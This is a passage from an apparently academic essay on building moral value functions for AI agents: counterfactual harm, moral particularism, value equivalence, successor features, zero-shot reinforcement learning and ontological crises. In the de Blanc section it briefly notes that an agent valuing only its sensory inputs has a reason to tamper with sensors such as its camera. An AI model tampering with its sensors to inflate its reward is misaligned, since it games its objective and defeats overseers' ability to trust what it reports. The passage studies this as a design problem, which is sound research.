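Adding a penalty for deaths after drug B gives the right choice for these patients without using counterfactuals, but it can fail in a new population. Suppose everyone there who dies after drug B would have died without it too, while the 20 who die after drug A would all have lived without it. With each drug, 80 patients still recover. The penalty now steers the agent toward the harmful drug, and retraining on new outcome data won't correct this, because the outcome data haven't changed.

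Richens and colleagues prove a general version. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Suppose an agent maximizes the user's own utility function, and the outcomes of the default action and some alternative overlap in value, that is, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the other. Then the way outcomes depend on actions can shift so that the agent may choose a strictly harmful action. A further theorem extends this to every "factual" objective, meaning any score computed from the action, the circumstances and the outcome, provided the outcomes of the default and two other actions overlap in the same way.

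The result about utility functions is weaker than it may sound, because its proof relies on a case in which the default and a harmful action have equal expected utility, so the agent may pick the harmful one. An agent that always chose the default in a tie would avoid this. The theorem about factual objectives is harder to get around. It uses two environments with identical outcome statistics, where the more harmful action in one is the less harmful in the other, so any score based on those statistics must go wrong in at least one of them. Neither theorem gives the probability that such a shift will occur.

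In the scoring formula, $\phi(\tau)$ has to become something like $\phi(\tau, M)$, where $M$ is a causal model that can be used to work out what would have happened to the same people under a different action. This rules out a list limited to facts about what happens, but not one that also includes facts about what would have happened.

### What a trial can't reveal

Those facts are hard to obtain. If 50 patients in 100 recover untreated and 80 recover on a drug, the drug could kill anywhere from 0 to 20 patients who would have lived without it. Drugs A and B are at the two ends of this range, and the paper's second treatment is in the middle. A larger trial doesn't narrow the range, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) makes the general point that even experimental data cannot identify the fraction of people a treatment leaves worse off.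 They can bound it, and data on patients' characteristics before treatment help to do so.

Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a full causal model could penalize the upper bound on harm. This is cautious, but the upper bound is 20 for both drug A and drug B, so the agent would again treat them alike. To tell them apart, it needs information beyond the trial's recovery rates, such as signs of an allergic reaction in the patients who died on drug B.

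In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues use a published model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole to calculate that a dose slightly below the most effective one loses 2% of the benefit and avoids 90% of the harm. The same caution applies to this result, because it assumes a particular relationship between how a patient responds to one dose and how the same patient would have responded to none. That assumption may well be reasonable, but the average effect of each dose does not establish it.

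Some statisticians would therefore do without counterfactual harm. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, prefer an "interventionist" definition, by which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the existing standard of care. One of their reasons is that comparing treatments by the number of people harmed can produce a cycle. They rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects) and compare three hypothetical options:

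| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore end up prescribing weak antibiotics. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment.

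This is a good objection to counting the people harmed while changing the baseline at every step. It is weaker against the formula above, which accounts for the size of each loss. If the default also stays fixed, each action gets a single score, so the rankings can't form a cycle. The interventionist definition has its own problem, since it counts neither drug in the original example as harmful.

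Part of the disagreement disappears as predictions improve. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) applies the interventionist test within groups of patients who share a relevant feature. If a blood test could identify the 20 patients whom drug B will kill, the forecast for that group would be 20 recoveries without the drug and none with it, which would reveal the problem without a counterfactual. As a world model represents more about individuals, ordinary predictions can supply more of what seemed to be counterfactual information, except where that information depends on traits that no test can detect.

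Observers of an AI face a similar limit. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), they can infer only approximately from its behavior how much harm it expects its decisions to cause.

### Preemption and the choice of default

Even with a perfect causal model, people disagree about which comparison defines harm. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Philosophers call this preemption. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so Alice did not harm him if harm means making someone worse off than he would otherwise have been. Yet most people think she did harm him.

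*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) includes causation in its definition of harm. An act harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default level of utility and the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The test for causation lets us hold other facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed the fact that Eve did not steal the clubs, Bob would still have them had Alice left them alone, so Alice harmed him.

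Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by measuring only the direct effect of Alice's theft on Bob and excluding its effect on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets whoever builds the model change the answer by choosing which effects to exclude. Richens and colleagues accept that there is a choice, and give two cases to show why it may be unavoidable. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive painlessly because a torturer is about to kill him slowly. The two cases have the same causal structure, but many people see harm only in the theft.

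They also argue that holding facts fixed can lead to a verdict of harm where there is none. Suppose a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier will die either way. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If one holds fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so by Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed the soldier.

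Both definitions need a default. Richens and colleagues use a default action, while Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility. Someone who decides not to give a friend golf clubs only fails to benefit the friend, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for harms the customer. Beckers and colleagues add the example of a diner who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one.

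Their main objection to default actions is a case in which a doctor follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's act counts as harmless because it is no worse than the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, not the morally best act, and that the natural baseline here is no treatment.

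In the two-drug example, the number of people harmed depends on the choice of default. Suppose that a doctor can prescribe either drug and that the default utility is survival. The 20 patients who die on drug A would have lived on drug B, which saves everyone the disease would have killed, and the 20 who die on drug B would have lived on drug A. By Beckers and colleagues' definition, each drug then harms 20 people, so the definition no longer distinguishes between them. However, they allow the default to vary with the circumstances. If it is whatever would have happened to each patient without treatment, drug A again harms no one and drug B harms 20.

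A causal model therefore supplies the comparisons, but it can't determine which one is morally relevant. That depends on what people are entitled to expect, and moral theories disagree about that. The safest feature map would probably include each person's outcome under every available action, so that each value function can apply its own baseline.

### Responsibility and freedom

Richens and colleagues note that researchers have also used causal models to define blame, intent and responsibility. A case from Beckers and colleagues shows why a record of events is not enough to determine these either. A self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its maker assumes that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and Bob is hurt, though less badly than in a collision. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but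 prevented something worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If he is right, there was a better alternative and the maker bears more responsibility, even though the crash itself is the same.

Freedom may depend even more on what never happens. Two people might each spend an evening at home because they want to. One could have gone out, but a guard would have stopped the other, who never tried to leave. Both evenings contain the same conversations and the same enjoyment. A detailed record might mention the guard, but the guard matters only because he would have stopped that person from leaving. To represent how free someone is, a model has to predict the results of attempts that the person never makes.

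### Reasons that change sides

Even if the world model can supply all these comparisons, particularists would doubt that anyone could list the features that matter and say how they combine. Their best-known argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a remark whose humor is usually a reason to make it. If the remark would also be offensive, its humor may be no reason at all, or even a reason to keep quiet. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who has done the most to develop particularism, calls the opposing view atomism. It holds that a feature that counts in favor of one act counts in favor of every act that has it.

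Holism is a serious problem for a value function that adds up features with fixed weights. Suppose a funny remark is worth 2, an offensive one −3, and one that is both −4, because the joke makes the insult worse. Adding the separate weights gives −1. A value function that evaluates the two features together can return −4, just as Dietrich and List's format allowed the properties that matter to vary with the context.

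Generalists, who defend moral principles, also reply that holism is compatible with strict principles as long as rules determine when a reason counts. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favor only when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law. That view is both holist and principled. Dancy answers that under holism any true principle would be a "cosmic accident". Whether that is so depends on what goodness is. If goodness were simply pleasure free of malice, it would be no accident that malicious pleasures are never good.

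The real threat to a value function is the stronger claim that no finite rule could express how the reasons in a case determine the verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that particularists who accept this claim can no longer explain what they mean by a reason. They say that a reason "counts in favor" of an act, but it is unclear what that means if nobody can express how reasons combine.

### Is there a pattern to learn?

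Another argument, from John McDowell, an important influence on particularism, is that moral concepts are shapeless in non-moral terms. A beating, a joke, a long silence and a name left off a guest list might all be cruel. Someone who understands cruelty can see what these acts share, but on McDowell's view someone who knew only their physical and psychological descriptions might find nothing that unites them. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) states the thesis as the claim that the actions to which a moral concept correctly applies have no natural property in common. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) argues that anyone who thinks concepts such as cruelty can't be split into a description plus an evaluation has to accept shapelessness, and with it a radical holism and particularism.

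If moral concepts are shapeless in this sense, there is no pattern in the non-moral facts for a feature map to capture. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to this view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They accept that verdicts are sensitive to detail. Someone who hears that an act broke a promise may judge it wrong, change their mind on hearing that it saved a life, and change it back on hearing that it also caused many deaths. But people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They argue that the best explanation is that the examples have something in common which learners pick up, since without a pattern past examples would be no guide to new ones.

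The pattern need not be simple. Tsu explains that Wittgenstein thought games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that all games may still share a disjunctive property, such as having feature 1 or feature 2 or feature 3. Tsu doubts that this explains much. Drawing on the philosopher Jay Garfield, he argues that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and nobody has produced such a pattern even for "game". If the pattern is too complex to state, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people learn it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* similarly suggests that the long search for definitions of knowledge and truth may have failed because no such definitions exist.

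Almost everyone in this debate accepts supervenience, the principle that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Supervenience guarantees that there is a function from complete non-moral descriptions to moral verdicts. A feature map that keeps every non-moral fact therefore always passes the earlier test.

Supervenience doesn't identify any detail that a model can safely omit, and it leaves open whether the function from facts to moral verdicts is anything more than a huge table. With only 30 yes-or-no facts there are over a billion possible cases, so correct verdicts on a million of them would cover less than a tenth of one percent. If there were no pattern, we could infer nothing about the rest from those million. Generalists and particularists agree that such a table would not be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant facts and would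 explain nothing. Supervenience therefore gives a feature map a function to approximate, but the approximation can be learned from examples only if there is a pattern.

### What a learned map would settle

Someone could train a feature map on examples without writing down a rule. Suppose a neural network trained on descriptions free of moral language, each labeled with the verdicts of competent judges, and then agreed with those judges about kinds of cases absent from its training data. This would be good evidence that a pattern exists. It would also weaken the learnability objection, because a finite learner would have learned a pattern that nobody can state.

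The result would count only against a strong version of shapelessness, which says that the cases a moral word applies to share no non-moral pattern. The weak version says only that no such pattern is part of the word's meaning, so someone could still discover one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests that reflection on concepts alone can't settle whether the strong version is true, and a learned map could provide part of the evidence. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain why moral classifications seem to go beyond non-moral ones. If he is right, shapelessness would not show that morality is special, which is a reason not to overinterpret either result.

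The experiment would be difficult to run properly. If a description contains words like "cruel" or "betrayed", its writer has already done much of the moral classifying, so a network that uses it has not started from non-moral facts. Failure would be hard to interpret, since the cause might be too little data or too small a network. If the network agreed with the judges, that would show that their judgments follow a pattern, but the judgments could still be wrong.

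Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, goes further and proposes treating metaethical theories as hypotheses about such learned representations. Moral realism, for example, would predict stable features, and relativism features that change with context. This seems too quick, because networks trained on similar human writing might develop the same stable features whether or not there are moral facts, and a realist can accept that what is right depends on context.

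A successful map also wouldn't settle the dispute between particularists and generalists about principles, because the network's accuracy is compatible with both views. McDowell compares moral knowledge to perception, in that a good person sees what a situation requires without deducing it from a rule. He could describe the network as having acquired something like that sensitivity. Generalists could point out that fluent speakers also hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without deducing it, although grammar has rules.

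For an agent that scores futures, this disagreement matters less than how the map behaves in unfamiliar cases. Some philosophers sympathetic to particularism think of moral wisdom as a skill that works in a wide range of situations but can fail in utterly new ones. A planner that searches through thousands of possible futures is likely to encounter some utterly new situations, and without a stated rule it is hard to tell in advance where the map will fail. Training also doesn't remove the need for counterfactuals. Suppose two populations have identical records of treatments and recoveries, but drug B kills patients in one and drug A kills patients in the other. A map that receives only these records will give each drug the same harm score in both populations, however many examples it was trained on.

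## Can one world model serve many value functions?

A feature map can use only what the world model predicts, and no model predicts everything. Anyone who trains a model therefore decides, often without noticing, which details it may get wrong. With a single known value function, these errors can be harmless because many details never affect the score. The problem is harder for a morally uncertain agent, which needs one model that works under several value functions, preferably including some that nobody has written down yet.

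### Accurate enough for one purpose

Reinforcement learning has an exact definition of a model that is accurate enough. Planning methods there mostly repeat a calculation called the Bellman update. It starts with a function $v$ that gives every state a number. For a policy $\pi$, it replaces the number of state $s$ with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average of the numbers of the states that may follow:

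$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

Repeating the update makes any starting function converge to the RL value function of $\pi$. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions can use the simpler model and get the same results.

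The dam example shows how wrong such a model can be. We can add a third outcome, in which nothing changes, perhaps because the authority abandons the project, and set its true probability to 0. Total wellbeing is 1,500 if the dam holds, −1,000 if it fails and 0 if nothing changes, so the true probabilities (0.9, 0.1 and 0) give a score of 1,250. A model with the probabilities 5/6, 0 and 1/6 also gives 1,250, even though it assigns no probability to the dam failing. If total wellbeing is the only function in the set, the two models are equivalent. But the second model gives a loss-weighted score of about 417 instead of 150, and a removals score of about −83 instead of −100. If the set also includes either of these functions, only the true probabilities give the right score for every function in it.

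Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the class of adequate models can only shrink, and that when the sets include every policy and function, only a perfect model is left. In an environment with 10 states, 2 actions and known rewards, a model of the transitions has 180 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues' bound implies that if the policies cover both actions, 5 independent functions leave at most 100 of these numbers free, and 10 leave none.

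A value function adds a new requirement on the world model only if it isn't a weighted sum of functions already in the set. A model that gives the right updates for total wellbeing and for the loss-weighted function therefore also gives them for any mixture of the two, but a model that is right for one mixture can be wrong for both functions. Suppose someone trains the model only on a half-and-half mixture, which gives the three outcomes values of 1,000, −2,000 and 0, and the correct average is 700. A model in which the dam holds with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing changes also gives 700, but its total-wellbeing score of 1,050 and its loss-weighted score of 350 are both wrong. Once the agent's credences in the two theories change, the model's score for the new mixture is wrong too. An agent that expects to revise its moral views should therefore train its model on each theory separately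 rather than on their average.

For a single reward, a model can omit even more. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires a model to match only the RL value functions of a given set of policies, not the updates of arbitrary functions. Even when that set includes every policy, many different models usually pass the test, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. The model can give arbitrary dynamics to any part of the state that never affects the reward, such as the background of an image.

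An agent rewarded only for wellbeing may not need to model promises. If breaking them doesn't affect anyone's wellbeing, the agent can choose perfectly with a model in which people keep or break promises at random, so testing its performance wouldn't reveal the flaw. This concern also applies in practice. *Proper Value Equivalence* shows that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that plans with a learned model, minimizes an upper bound on the model's error in estimating the value of policies under the training reward.

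### Predict the features first, choose the weights later

Another approach is to predict a list of features and leave their weights open. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trace this method, called successor features, to work by André Barreto and colleagues in 2017. It begins with a list of features $f(s,a,s')$ for each step, such as the wellbeing people gain and the number of promises the agent breaks during that step. (The feature map $\phi$ takes a whole trajectory, whereas $f$ describes one step.) The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of these quantities that one can expect after starting in state $s$ with action $a$ and then following the policy:

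$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} f(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

An agent can learn them from single steps, without simulating whole futures, because they obey a recursion:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

Suppose the next step adds 1 unit of wellbeing and breaks no promise, the discount factor is 0.9, and the successor features from the following state onward are (10, 2). The successor features now are (1 + 0.9 × 10, 0 + 0.9 × 2), or (10, 1.8).

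If a value function gives each feature a fixed weight, a policy's score is the dot product of its expected features and the weights, $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Suppose policy A has expected features of 10 units of wellbeing and 2 broken promises, and policy B has 7 units and none. Under a theory that counts only wellbeing, with weights (1, 0), A scores 10 and B scores 7. Under a theory that also deducts 2 per broken promise, with weights (1, −2), A scores 6 and B still scores 7. The policies tie when the deduction is 1.5. Changing the weights doesn't require running the world model again, so an agent can score a policy under a hundred theories with little more computation than under one.

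This only evaluates policies the agent already has. A policy C with features (9, 0.5) would score 8 under the second theory, but an agent that has learned only A and B can't evaluate it. The agent can do somewhat better than picking A or B by choosing, in each state, the action that scores highest under any policy it has learned. The resulting policy is at least as good as the best of those policies. Alternatively, a designer can train one network that takes the weights as an input and learns a policy for each setting. Di Ventura and colleagues find that, in a small grid world, different methods have comparable total errors and mostly trade one source of error for another.

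The value function must also be a weighted sum of the features, though the features can be nonlinear. For example, the value function can triple the weight on losses if gains and losses are separate features, and a prioritarian can add up the square roots of people's wellbeing if each square root is a feature. But someone has to choose these features before training. Di Ventura and colleagues explain that this choice determines which aspects of the environment the features preserve, and therefore which rewards they can express accurately.

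The discount factor is also built into the summary. At a factor of 0.95 per year, a death in 50 years counts about 8% as much as a death today. Changing the weights can't correct this for a theory on which both deaths matter equally, because the successor features have already added the discounted years together.

### How far zero-shot reinforcement learning has come

Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to build an agent that can handle any reward function. The agent first trains on records of an environment that contain no rewards. Given a reward function, it then has to produce a good policy without further training or planning.

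Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, compared 11 methods on 13 tasks in a maze and with simulated walking bodies. The best method learns its features and long-run predictions together, from how states tend to follow one another. It reached 81% of the performance of an agent trained on the same data with the actual rewards, and 85% on the best dataset. All the environments were deterministic. With $d$ features, the guarantee of an exactly optimal policy covers only a $d$-dimensional family of rewards.

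The choice of features mattered a great deal. On a ring with any number of positions, two features (the sine and cosine of the agent's angle) are enough to find the best route to every position. In the maze, the two coordinates $x$ and $y$ describe the agent's position completely, but successor features built on them could not solve the task. A weighted sum $ax+by$ always increases in one direction, so it can't be highest at a place in the middle. A weighted sum could likewise fail to represent a moral theory on which a moderate amount of something is best, even if the model predicts the amount perfectly.

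Performance in 2026 was still far from reliable. OGBench is a benchmark of simulated robots navigating mazes, moving objects and solving puzzles. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) raised one leading method's average success rate on 45 of its tasks from 38.0% to 48.4% by encouraging the model to describe each state with fewer active features. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate, averaged over five ways of learning features, from 28.7% to 35.1%. In one group of maze tasks with camera images, none of the combinations the paper tested succeeded more than 0.1% of the time.

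Both papers attribute part of the problem to how the agent finds the weights. It usually receives a sample of states with their rewards and picks the weights that minimize the average squared error. Suppose somebody dies in one of 1,000 sampled states, which has a reward of −1,000, and all the others have a reward of 0. The only relevant feature is whether an ambulance is present, and there is one in the fatal state and in 9 harmless ones. The best fit gives this feature a weight of −100. The agent then underestimates how bad the death is by a factor of ten and avoids harmless states that have an ambulance.

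Adding features would help in this example if one of them separated the fatal state from the rest, but it doesn't reliably help in practice. In a maze task that Tu and colleagues tested, the usual fit succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features and 9.2% with 500. Their correction widens the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward states and those of all other states, and it succeeded between 79% and 88% of the time at every number of features they tried. A moral version would presumably also have to separate the worst states from neutral ones.

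The agent may not have a labeled sample. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) point out in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* that when rewards come from something like direct user feedback, the agent has to discover them by interacting with its environment. If the feedback consists of people's moral judgments, the agent might have to do something wrong to learn that people object to it.

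Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, also notes that successor features can handle new tasks but not new dynamics. A law that changes how people respond to the agent could therefore make them obsolete. Ollivier then derives which features perform best on average over random rewards, for an agent that stays close to a reference policy. If the agent is far-sighted, these features carry long-range information. They are a sensible default when nothing is known about future rewards, but moral theories are not random rewards, and some depend on very local facts, such as whether one patient consented.

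### What expected totals lose

Even perfect successor features are averages, and some moral theories depend on more than averages. If a coin flip gives one of two people a wellbeing of 10 and the other 0, each person's expected wellbeing is 5, the same as if both got 5 for certain. Successor features that track each person's wellbeing are therefore (5, 5) in both cases, but the expected wellbeing of the worse-off person is 0 with the coin flip and 5 without it.

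In this example the designer can add the worst-off person's level as a third feature. That stops working when wellbeing builds up over time. Suppose Ann and Ben share 10 units on Monday and another 10 on Tuesday, with no discounting.

| Plan | Final levels | Expected total for each | Worst-off at the end | Worst-off on each day, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin picks one person, who gets everything on both days | 20 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
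| A coin picks who gets everything on Monday, and the other person gets everything on Tuesday | 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Each person gets 5 on both days | 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adding up the daily feature gives the second plan the same score as the first, although nobody ends up badly off under the second. The theory requires comparing two totals and taking the smaller, but a step-by-step reward takes the smaller amount each day and adds those up.

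*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning as linear in a policy's occupancy, meaning how often the policy is expected to visit each state and take each action. The paper shows that methods built for linear objectives can miss the best policy when the objective is not linear. Its counterexample has one state and two actions, and the goal is to use both actions equally often.

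A moral counterpart is a doctor who has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Ann and Ben, with equal claims to it. A theory of fairness requires giving each an equal chance. If Ann gets the dose with probability $p$, and the rewards for treating Ann and Ben are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expected reward is $p\,r_A+(1-p)\,r_B$. This is linear in $p$, so it is highest when one patient gets the dose for certain, unless $r_A=r_B$, in which case every lottery is equally good. No choice of rewards makes a fair lottery the only best policy, but a score such as $-(p-\tfrac12)^2$ does.

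As a remedy, Bagatella and colleagues propose learning a family of policies that includes random ones, then searching it for the policy that does best under whatever function of occupancy the user supplies. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the family contains a nearly optimal policy for every differentiable function.

That would handle the doctor's lottery, but not the first two plans in the table. If the state records only the day, both plans have the same occupancy, because under each plan Ann has a one-half chance of getting the 10 units on Monday and a one-half chance on Tuesday. Any function of occupancy, linear or not, therefore gives the two plans the same score. To score them differently, the designer has to add each person's running total to the state. The designer can then use an ordinary reward that arrives on Tuesday evening and equals the lower total. This is the same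 method as keeping a list of promises still in force, but it requires a thousand running totals for a model of a thousand people.

### Rare and faint events

A model may lose important facts even earlier, while it is learning to predict. The usual training method, maximum likelihood, favors models that assign high probability to what happened. The average penalty for a wrong probability depends on how often the event occurs and how wrong the model is, not on how much the event matters to anyone.

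Suppose an accident has a probability of 1 in 10,000 each day, but a model puts it at 1 in a million. This error adds about 0.00036 per day to the model's expected log loss, measured with natural logarithms. If the same model gives rain a probability of 55% when the true figure is 50%, that error adds about 0.0050, or 14 times as much. A model trained to minimize log loss, with the capacity to correct only one of these errors, would correct the rain forecast. But if the accident would reduce wellbeing by a million units, the model would estimate the expected harm at 1 unit per day when it is actually 100.

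Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can select a model that is not value equivalent to the real environment, even when the limited class of models under consideration contains one that is.

Faint events pose a similar problem. In an image of a million pixels, a person in the distance may cover only 100. If the training penalty is an average over pixels, leaving that person out affects 0.01% of them. A model can avoid this by predicting a compressed description of the next state instead of an image, but then the description may become too simple. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) find in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* that this objective, used alone, tends to make the features of different states more alike, probably because similar descriptions are easy to predict. This reduces the range of rewards the features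 can express. Adding a term that keeps the features diverse was enough to match or beat more complicated methods, though diversity doesn't guarantee that the features include anything morally important.

A designer who knows what matters can build it into the model directly. Touati and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent received camera images but had to predict only its future position. In principle, this recovers every reward that is a function of position, even if it is not linear in the coordinates. A designer could do the same with wellbeing, consent and promises if the training data recorded them.

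Training a world model for particular value functions keeps information about a rare accident if at least one of those functions gives the accident enough weight, but it may discard information needed to apply a later theory. Training for prediction doesn't depend on any theory, but it gives little weight to rare and faint events. It seems sensible to combine the two and give extra weight to events that are grave under at least one candidate theory, though this would still miss a harm that nobody has thought of.

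### Do capable agents need a world model anyway?

One might hope that these gaps will close as agents become more capable, because an agent that can achieve many different goals has to know a lot about its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this claim. They consider an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The goals are sequences such as reaching one state, then taking a certain action, then reaching another state, or a choice among several such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The agent's choices alone then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability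 $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof estimates the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Both require trying $a$ in $s$ a fixed number of times. The agent achieves the first goal if $s'$ follows at most $k$ times, and the second if $s'$ follows more than $k$ times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. Repeating this with different values of $k$ shows where the agent switches goals, and the value of $k$ at the switch, divided by the number of tries, is close to the probability.

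Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem shows that such an agent's policy encodes a model, but it doesn't show that the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions needs no model.

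The formula also shows that a capable agent may not know how likely a rare event is. If the accident has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the agent is optimal for all goals up to a depth of 10,001, the error bound is about 0.00014. This is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem is consistent with an estimate of zero. Richens and colleagues note that agents with imperfect performance or limited horizons may not have to learn such transitions.

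Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, if their failure rate $\delta$ is below one half. The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can pursue the test goals by moving at random, but it still has to know which of two test goals is more likely to succeed, because the goals concern the real states. If the goals concerned only observations, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about its world, which is the same problem as with the camera in the valley.

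Goals about states don't ensure that the model contains moral features either, because the theorem takes the set of states as given. Suppose a model of a hospital has states that record where each patient is and whether the patient has recovered, but not whether the patient consented to treatment. An agent could achieve every goal about location and recovery, and have accurate probabilities for all the transitions, without any information about consent. If a designer adds consent to the states, the theorem covers it too, as long as the agent is also good at goals that mention consent, but the designer has to identify the moral feature first.

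Even accurate transition probabilities would not be enough to determine harm, since drugs A and B have the same recovery rate. Similarly, Richens and colleagues note that if two variables change at the same time, an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which affects the other.

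## How can a moral feature be located inside a model that was not built around it?

A designer who includes a variable for consent in a hospital model knows where to find it. When a model learns from data, nobody chooses its variables, and further learning may replace them. Applying a value function that refers to consent or suffering therefore requires a way to find those features among the variables that proved useful for prediction.

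### When the model changes and the goal does not

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the clearest early statement of the difficulty. An agent may have a utility function over the states of its model and then replace that model with a better one. The old utility function assigns no values to the new states, so the agent can't plan until it has translated its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent taught classical physics that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, its definition no longer refers to anything. An agent that cares only about its own sensory inputs avoids the crisis, since those stay the same when the model changes, but it has a reason to tamper with sensors such as its camera.

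De Blanc's solution is to map each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If $U$ is the old utility function and $g(s\mid s')$ is the probability that the map assigns to old state $s$ given new state $s'$, the translated utility function is

$$U'(s')=\sum_{s} g(s\mid s')\,U(s)$$

To find $g$, he looks for a pair of maps between the models, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. If we take a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The models should also agree about what the agent will see. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the best pair of maps has the smallest total.

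He tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, and the best result of ten runs was this:

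| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Utility if the goal is old cell 4 | Utility if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The third column is de Blanc's case, and the agent still goes to the right end, as it should. The last column is a variation in which the agent wanted to stand in the third of the four cells because there was a window beside it. The translated goal sends it to the new cell 4, even if the window is beside the new cell 3. Neither model represents windows, so the map is based only on the agent's movements and observations.

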